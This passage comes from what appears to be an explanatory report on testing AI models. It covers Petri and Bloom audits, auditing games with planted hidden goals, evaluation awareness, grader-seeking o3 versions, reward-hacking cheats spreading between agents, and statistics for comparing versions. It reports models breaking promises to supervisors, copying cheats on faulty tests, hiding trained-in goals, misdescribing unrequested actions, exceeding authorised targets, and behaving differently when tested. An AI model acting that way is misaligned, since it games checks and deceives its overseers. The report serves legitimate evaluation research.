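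Tafveez then tested the effects of a points penalty for looking at the evidence separately from those of a duty to fix any problems found. With neither, all four models always looked. A penalty of 60 points, against a reward of 100 for a successful launch, cut the rate to 33% for GPT-5.5 and 18% for o3. Without the penalty, the duty had much less effect, reducing o3's rate to 86% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 96%. The models skipped the evidence mostly to avoid the penalty, so training them to accept responsibility would probably not have addressed the main cause.

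The models' own explanations wouldn't have helped much. Nearly all described weighing the chance of a problem against its cost, yet raising the stated chance from 10% to 70% changed how often a model looked by at most 21 percentage points.

Once testers know which behaviour to look for, they can measure how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool for this. A tester writes a description of the behaviour, and a model invents scenarios that might bring it out. Another model plays out the scenarios with the model under test, and a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours, including sabotage and encouraging users' delusions, in 16 models. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each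 model and behaviour. Because the scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour, the result is not an estimate of how often users will encounter it.

Anthropic has also tried automating the next steps, which are fixing the model and retesting it. Besides running the experiments on small models described in the previous section, it asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

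The retest needs fresh cases, because the best of 50 methods may have come out ahead only by happening to suit the original tests. In the experiments on small models, some of the fresh cases came from Petri, a tool that creates new conversations each time.

### One model testing another

To test how a model behaves as an office assistant, researchers used to write the emails, documents and software tools for a fake office, run the model, and read everything it did. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses other models to do most of this work.

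A tester writes a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language what to investigate. An auditor model turns it into a scenario and plays every part except that of the model being tested (the target). It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), sends messages as the user, invents tools, and makes up the results when the target uses them. If an approach doesn't work, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

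In the first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. On an overall score for misaligned behaviour, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored about 0.15, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored more than 0.4. Anthropic's own model, Sonnet 4.5, came first by a slight margin, but the company acknowledged that the model's tendency to speculate about being in a test made precise comparisons difficult.

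Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seed instructions and used two auditor models and three judges, which gave 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores for each target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. A specific fault found in the transcripts is more useful to a developer than an average score. Grok 4, for example, repeatedly took actions that nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned.

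The averages are hard to interpret alone because they depend on the choice of seeds. If testers replaced half the seeds with requests for gardening advice, most models' deception scores would fall, although the models would be no more honest. Anthropic therefore advises using the scores to compare models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) offers some outside support for this. It compared models that had their usual safeguards with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour separated the two almost perfectly. This was an easy contrast, though, and the aim was only to show that at least one of Petri's 38 default scores worked.

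When an audit finds no problem, the auditor may also have failed to detect one. Gupta and colleagues instructed one model to become increasingly enthusiastic and had several auditors test it alongside an ordinary copy. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the two models' average scores differed by one point out of ten, while other auditors found a difference of about six points. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), the results can also depend on the background material the auditor receives.

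Even a good auditor will miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in a thousand, the chance of seeing it at least once in 362 conversations is 1 − 0.999^362, or about 30%. Auditors can improve the odds by steering conversations towards trouble, but only towards kinds that the seed's author or the auditor model has thought of.

Petri is now widely used. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the AI Security Institute relies on it heavily when testing whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would trust the results. The move deals with the conflict of interest over who runs the tool, but users still have to choose whose models act as auditor and judge.

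### Planting a fault to test the search

Researchers need a model with a known fault to find out how much a search for faults misses. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular fault, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is.

Anthropic's best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), used a model with a secret goal. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a separate model that scores its answers. The model in the game aimed to do whatever reward models score highly, whether or not users wanted it. It could describe this goal but had learned not to reveal it. Several teams of researchers played the game. It is hard to collect enough results for reliable statistics, because skilled auditors are scarce and each person can play only once before knowing the answer.

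An AI auditor can start again with no memory of the last attempt. In July 2025 Anthropic reported results for three of them:

| Auditing agent | Its task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, working alone | Find the secret goal in the game | 13% of attempts |
| Investigator, many runs pooled | The same | 42% of attempts |
| Test builder | Write a test that separates models with a named fault from models without it | 88% of attempts |
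| Broad prober | Find planted faults without being told what to look for | 7 of 10 faults |

The investigator tended to fixate on its first idea, so pooling many runs helped. It also depended on tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data, which most outside testers don't have. The broad prober found its seven faults by producing many suspicious conversations, which a person still had to review. The test builder did best, but it had the easiest task because someone had already told it what the fault was.

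The investigator's scores may overstate its ability, because Anthropic had only one such game and used it both to develop the agent and to test it. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, by Sam Marks, lists problems with the game itself. The training made the model strange in ways unrelated to its goal. The training also included documents that more or less stated what was wrong with the model, and Marks points out that an auditor who found one would have most of the answer.

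*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provided many more games. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each one and submitted ten guesses. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

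With only an ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Summaries of Petri conversations slightly reduced the success rate, from 35.5% to 30.9%, but they helped with some faults. For example, the investigator recognised a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri's help, and in 17 of 64 without it. Petri's standard seeds at the time mostly involved opportunities for serious sabotage, so they were a poor match for many of the planted behaviours.

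These success rates are generous, since a real audit would have no answer key and someone would have to investigate all ten guesses. They also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. For models trained on documents describing their behaviour, the best tool led to success more than 80% of the time. It helped much less with models trained on examples of the same behaviours, and hardly at all if those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. Real faults arise in other ways, so a 58% success rate on planted faults doesn't mean an audit will find 58% of a new model's real ones.

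Marks also suggests testing auditors on released models, using faults that users later discovered. For example, an auditor could look for the sycophancy in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. These faults would be natural rather than planted, but the test would include only those that somebody had noticed. Descriptions of them may also be in newer auditors' training data.

Planted faults are also useful for checking targeted tests. Gupta and colleagues instructed ten models to behave oddly, hid the instructions from the auditor and judge, and compared the models with ordinary copies. Bloom separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was a model told to promote itself, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. They also scored 40 conversations by hand. The best judge model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86, and it agreed with them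 most reliably on very mild and very severe cases.

### When a model can tell it is in a test

Evaluation awareness can distort the results of all these methods, because a model that recognises a test may act more carefully than it would with real users. The simplest way to measure it is to count the transcripts in which the model writes that it may be in a test. This count is a minimum, since it leaves out cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't say so.

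Researchers can look for signs of that in a model's internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of a sample of training episodes, a monitor found signs that the model was representing a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Representing a grader is similar to evaluation awareness but not identical, because a model in training really has a grader.

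Models vary a lot in how often they write that they might be in a test. In the Petri 2.0 tests, Gemini 3 Pro did so much more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much less often than recent Claude models. More capable models may be better at recognising tests, but models may also differ in how readily they write down their suspicions.

Evaluators mostly respond to models' awareness of being tested by making their tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions with more concrete detail. It also added a second model that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a new version if one looks implausible. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced how often the models mentioned being tested by 21.7%, the checker alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are median relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned testing in 20%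 of conversations would now do so in about 10.5%. Anthropic has no firm evidence yet of how much unspoken awareness fell.

The added realism also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more routine material. The drop therefore did not necessarily mean that the models were safer. A test has to be realistic and also present the choice being tested clearly enough for the target to notice it.

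Dish, which Meridian Labs and the AI Security Institute built as an addition to Petri, goes further by replacing the target's invented surroundings with the software people use it with in practice. Meridian Labs explains that the target gets its real system prompt and tools, while the auditor plays only the human user. The institute had earlier built its own simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

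*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) combined Dish with repeated criticism and revision of the auditor's messages. The combination tripled the rate at which Petri's conversations won realism comparisons, and models made far fewer unprompted remarks about being in a test. But the work with Dish used only 12 seed instructions suited to coding and a reworded version of each.

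Even a realistic test environment can give a model reason to suspect that it is being tested. For example, to see whether a model would misuse unusual authority, testers have to give it some, and the model may find that odd. A low rate of bad behaviour is therefore weaker evidence when the model often mentions testing, and evaluators should report that rate together with how often the model mentions testing.

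### Models that aim to please the grader

A model may behave well because it has learned to do whatever earns a high score. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a model that just does whatever scores well will behave identically. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes the grader rewards.

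Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy of each version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Putting the same claims in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or taken them for a test.

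Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and faced a programming task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows the share of attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
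| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An ordinary honesty test resembles the second column, since the model can usually guess that honesty earns a good score. Judged by that column alone, the late version looks more honest than the early one, with 9% broken promises against 24%. But the first column shows that the late version's good behaviour depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

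These versions came from a run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Later versions might just have been better at absorbing documents. To test this, the researchers used documents in which different parties preferred different harmless coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. The models sided with the grader more often as training went on. When the documents instead set users' preferences against those of OpenAI's leaders, the results changed much less. Better absorption alone should have changed both results about equally.

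Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on faults they had deliberately trained into a model. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leaders, and the method usually identified the right party. It was least successful with the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think their training hadn't made the preference for users strong enough, and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

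They then applied the method to models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Learning to cheat seems to make models more sensitive to graders in general, though by very different amounts.

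### Faults that spread between agents

The tests so far have examined one model at a time, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents can learn to cheat from their teammates. The Harvard Business School study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of one of six frontier models.

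Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to tailor their code to pass the test, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. An automated check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

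Both team figures come from GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model in 14 of the 17 experiments. The teams also produced their own cheats, which may have appeared mostly on problems where the model was likely to cheat anyway. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid chose what the record contained, and the difference for Luna was smaller. Luna cheated 44% of the time with no accepted cheat in the record and 96% with one. The rates were 9% and 86% for GPT-4.1, and 17% and 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

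Luna's 44% was already far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave agents working alone the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. So some of the difference between agents working alone and those in teams came from the wording of the instructions.

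Cheats spread even after they were rejected. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they learn a working method from seeing the cheat. The evidence supports both. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, so the label matters, but most agents still copied the code. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better when the cheat had no label (20% of agents still cheated) than when the system had accepted it (82%).

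It is less clear whether the habit lasts. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

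Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore can't show how often cheating would start in a real team or whether other kinds of misbehaviour would spread the same way.

Vaid's experiments show that a test of a single agent can badly underestimate how often the same model will cheat in a team. Luna's 7% was a fair measure of how it behaved alone, with those instructions. A developer who plans to use it in teams should repeat the test with a shared record, both with honest work in it and with a cheat that the system has accepted. The comparison between models may also change. Opus 5.5 did best in Vaid's experiments, but Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

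## Comparing one model version with the next

Google released four Gemini models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. With each release, the developer and its customers want to know whether the new version is better than the old one, and whether it is less safe. They can find out by testing both versions, provided nothing else differs between the two runs. For example, a model that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat most of the time in a team, so a score for the old version working alone can't be compared with a score for the new version working in a team.

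### What has to stay the same

Changing an evaluation's tasks can change how models rank, even if the models stay the same. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). A month later, Astra scored 57 and Argon 50 on a new edition of the index, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) had added two benchmarks, revised three and dropped three others.

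This can easily spoil a comparison of two versions. In November, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 on the company's index for coding agents, and its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 55. Carbon had scored 59 in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so comparing Neon's score with that one would show no progress. The test had probably changed rather than the models, because Claude Opus 5.5 had also dropped four points, from 62 to 58.

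A new grader is harder to notice, because the questions look the same. When Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to two questions in a test of long documents and started using a new grading model, it warned in *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) that old and new scores were not directly comparable. Testers who have kept the old model version's answers can regrade them with the new grader, which is usually much cheaper than running the model again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping full logs of the model's work and the grader's, and numbering each edition of a test so that every score can be traced to a specific edition.

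Prompts can favour either version. If a team has spent months rewording its prompts until version A does well, version B may misinterpret them and appear worse than A. If the team then rewrites the prompts for B alone, the comparison can favour B instead. The simplest remedy is to run both versions with both sets of prompts.

A score can depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets and how many must succeed. A model that solves a task on half its attempts scores 50% with one attempt, 97% if one success in five attempts is enough, and 3% if all five must succeed. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists some tests that count single attempts and one that uses "pass^5", a label that normally means all five must succeed. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a version gives a forbidden answer on 1% of attempts, it fails on 1% of requests when testers try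 each request once, and on nearly 10% when they try each one ten times and count any forbidden answer as a failure.

Most recent models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much. That gap is larger than most gaps between successive versions. Neon's headline score was 61, one point ahead of Carbon's, but Neon had run at "xhigh" effort and Carbon at "high". They tied when both ran at high effort. Neon was still an improvement, because at that setting it cost less than half as much per task at standard prices. A buyer with a fixed budget might therefore prefer to compare versions at equal cost.

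A higher effort setting doesn't always raise a model's score. On GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh, while Carbon scored 28.4% at high. Neon was therefore five points ahead of Carbon when both ran at high, but slightly behind when Neon ran at xhigh and Carbon at high.

The company that hosts a model can also affect the result. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and some store the weights less precisely or limit the length of answers to save money. Artificial Analysis compared 103 of these services with copies of the models that it ran itself, and 24 scored lower by a statistically significant margin. At the usual 95% standard, chance alone would produce only two or three such results. If testers use one host for the old version and another for the new, they may blame the new version for a drop in score that the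 host caused.

### Two results for one model on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with unstated rules, when the test's makers used one scaffold, and 70.3% when they used another. Mowshowitz quoted both results that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference, using results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The adapted set-up has the two features that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The best results for the two versions of Astra were:

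| Version | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard set-up shows an improvement of 7.6 points between versions. The adapted one shows almost none, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the top of the scale in that set-up. Comparing scores across the two set-ups would be misleading. Going from GPT-6 Astra's standard score to GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score would show a gain of 37 points, most of it from the scaffold. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's adapted score with GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score would make the newer version look 30 points worse.

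The scaffold also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. With the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapted one, it was at least 96.7% at every setting, including no reasoning. Testers therefore can't assume that effort affects scores the same way in different scaffolds.

ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models and makes each model decide what to remember. The adapted set-up measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The standard results are more useful for comparing these two versions because they still leave room for a difference. The adapted results would be better evidence of whether either version has a dangerous ability, since a user can turn those features on.

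### Whether the difference could be chance

If testers keep everything else fixed and give the same 500 prompts to two versions of a model, version A might fail on 20 and version B on 10. Another 500 prompts might have produced a different result, so the lower failure count may not mean that version B is an improvement.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the testers could have used. The standard error estimates how much a score typically varies from one sample to another. For a failure rate *p* on *n* prompts, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That gives 0.88 percentage points for A's rate of 4%, and 0.63 for B's rate of 2%. If the two versions had answered separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

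√(0.88² + 0.63²) ≈ 1.08 percentage points.

The versions differ by 2 points, or about 1.9 standard errors, which is just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 95% level.

This calculation wastes information, because both versions answered the same prompts. Suppose that 9 prompts defeated both versions, 11 defeated only A, and 1 defeated only B. The other 479 defeated neither. Only the 12 prompts on which the versions disagreed can show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1, in either direction, is

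2 × (1 + 12) ÷ 2¹² ≈ 0.006.

Statisticians call this an exact McNemar test. The result now passes the 95% standard easily (which requires a figure below 0.05), although neither version's score has changed. How much pairing helps depends on how many failures the versions share:

| Prompts that defeat both | Only A fails | Only B fails | p, exact paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
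| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |

Miller recommends a paired method that also works for scores other than pass or fail. The tester subtracts one version's score from the other's on each question, then calculates the standard error of the average difference. In this example the standard error is 0.69 points, so the gap between the two versions is about 2.9 standard errors. The exact test is safer with only 12 disagreements, but the two methods agree here. Miller expects pairing to help in most comparisons, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. Readers can make a paired comparison only if the developer publishes more than the two totals. For pass-or-fail results, it's enough to publish how many questions each version failed that the other passed.

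A developer deciding whether to release B may care more about ruling out a large decline than about proving an improvement. Even the calculation for separate samples gives some reassurance, because its 95% interval runs from B being 0.1 points worse to 4.1 points better. With Miller's paired method, the interval runs from 0.7 to 3.3 points better. A result that falls short of the 95% standard therefore doesn't show that nothing has changed, and the interval indicates how large a change the test could have missed.

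All of these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics test, are 250 problems in ten languages. When Miller allowed for this grouping with Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, it tripled. If all 11 prompts that defeated only A were rewordings of two requests, the figure of 0.006 would greatly exaggerate the evidence for B.

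Models also give different answers to the same prompt, so a second run of version A might fail on a partly different set of 20. Testers can reduce this noise by averaging the scores of several answers to each question. In one of Miller's examples, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Additional answers help less and less, because they don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

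Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to remove the noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at the new temperature. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can even make the score less precise. The international network notes that answers can still vary at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how a provider processes requests in batches.

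Before they start, testers should work out how many questions they need. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Detecting a difference half that size takes about four times as many. A small test may be fine for finding faults, but it will miss most small changes between versions.

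A developer that checks two equally good versions on 20 unrelated properties, using the 95% standard for each, has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is due only to luck. Counting wins can be just as misleading. In an example Miller invented, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon on two of three tests, by about three points each, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5. Only Galleon's win is hard to put down to chance, mainly because that test has 5,000 independent questions.

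### More capable, but more likely to guess

Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Gemini 4 Argon on the Intelligence Index in October 2026. It also answered 58% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, compared with 48% for Argon. But on the questions it failed to answer correctly, Carbon gave a wrong answer 11% of the time, compared with 4% for Argon. This guessing rate was still lower than that of any other model Artificial Analysis had tested except Argon. The rate was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

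Artificial Analysis ran both Gemini models at high effort. Their average cost per task on the index was nearly identical, at $7.76 for Carbon and $7.68 for Argon, and so were their prices per token (a token is a short piece of text). It therefore seems unlikely that the newer model guessed more because the same effort label meant more computation. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the difference in guessing rates would be about four standard errors even if the test had only 1,000 questions.

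Comparing guessing rates is also complicated, because there were fewer questions that Carbon failed to answer correctly, and those were probably harder on average. But Carbon's higher rate doesn't come only from this smaller denominator, because it also gave more wrong answers. The published rates imply about 21 wrong answers per 1,000 questions from Argon and 46 from Carbon.

Carbon gives about 100 more right answers per 1,000 questions than Argon, but also about 25 more wrong ones. Argon is the better choice for uses where a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

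The nine-point gain hides almost all of this because guessing has a weight of only 5% in the index. The increase in guessing took about a third of a point off Carbon's lead. A developer that tracked only the index would have approved the change without noticing that guessing had increased.

Using an older score for Argon would have reversed the conclusion. In September, Artificial Analysis measured Argon's guessing rate at 15% on the previous edition of AA-Omniscience. Compared with Carbon's 11%, that would suggest Google had made the newer model more careful. The new edition removed some questions, added others and corrected faulty ones, but GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%, so it's unclear why Argon's fell so far. The October comparison is still fairer because both models were tested on the same edition, but such a large unexplained change is a good reason to test Argon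 again.

### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model

Developers often compare a new model's misbehaviour with an older model's in a system card, which reports the tests they ran before release. They often put the best results in the launch announcement. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's most aligned and supports this with one such comparison. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

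Both models took the same test, which is the most important thing to hold fixed. OpenAI states that Sol ran without its production safeguards but doesn't state, in the sentence reporting the result, whether Astra did too. If Astra had safeguards, some of the improvement may come from the difference in safeguards rather than the difference in models. The sentence also omits the effort setting, scaffold and number of trials.

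If Sol's 48% is a simple share of trials, rounded to the nearest whole percent, Sol must have had at least 21 trials, because no smaller number can produce that figure. With exactly 21 trials each, Sol would have gone beyond its target 10 times and Astra never. If the two models were equally likely to do this, the chance of so large a difference would be about 1 in 2,000. Astra's true rate could still be as high as 13%, whereas with 1,000 trials the upper bound would be about 0.3%. The announcement is therefore good evidence of a large improvement on this test, but readers can't tell how close to zero Astra's rate is.

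The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. OpenAI knew about the fault before it released Astra and may have trained the model on similar cases. Anthropic's blackmail experiments showed that such training can improve a test score without fixing the wider problem. Astra may also have been better at recognising that it was in a test.

Greater skill could also explain part of the change. The test includes difficult tasks as well as impossible ones, and some that were too hard for Sol may have been manageable for Astra. Astra might then score better because it could finish more tasks within its limits, even if it were just as likely as Sol to break the rules when stuck. OpenAI could check this by reporting both models' rates on the impossible tasks alone, where extra skill wouldn't let Astra finish.

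## Tracking capability and safety over several years

OpenAI could give GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same test because the two models came out within months of each other. Using the same test gets harder over several years. By the time the tenth model is released, the test may be too easy, its questions may be in the training data, or its makers may have replaced it. The first model may no longer be available to take the replacement test.

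### How tests wear out

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only remaining problem that no AI model had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, 14 months after launching it.

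A percentage score also distorts progress as it rises. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) had grown by the same factor, about 1.6, every month between those two scores. The score would have risen by 22 points between the fourth month and the sixth, but by less than four between the twelfth and the fourteenth. Someone looking at the chart would think progress had stalled. If the next model's odds were ten times higher, its score would rise by only about two points.

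The first and last scores in this series also come from different versions of the tier, since OpenAI reports Astra's score on version 2. This matters little for a gap between 5% and 97.6%, but a revision that removes a few faulty problems could easily change a score by two or three points.

Leaked test questions are a bigger problem for a long series of evaluations than for a single comparison. Each new model is trained on later data than the last, and that data is more likely to include the questions. Scores can therefore rise year after year even if the models don't otherwise improve.

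Replacing a test that has become too easy introduces a bias. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that the makers of some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, removed questions that the best models of the day could answer. Scores on such a test start near zero by design, whatever the models can do. Also, no ordinary benchmark covers the whole range from GPT-2, which could barely write a paragraph, to a model that can finish a programming project.

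### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, proposed a measure that could cover that range. They rate each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's 50% time horizon.

The researchers started with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers had no usable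 human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated the lengths of those.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and software marks the attempts as passes or failures. The researchers fit a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = *b* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*).

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds fall by the slope *b* each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

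A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 would have about a 23% chance of succeeding at a four-hour task. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.2).

| Length of task for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
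| 8 hours | 14% |

On the same curve, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 50% horizon of 60 minutes is halved 2.31 times. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds on this curve, but METR doesn't publish one. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

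The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

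Finally, the researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. If the doubling time is seven months, a model released 14 months after our example should have a four-hour horizon, and should succeed on the four-hour task half the time.

### From two seconds to a working week

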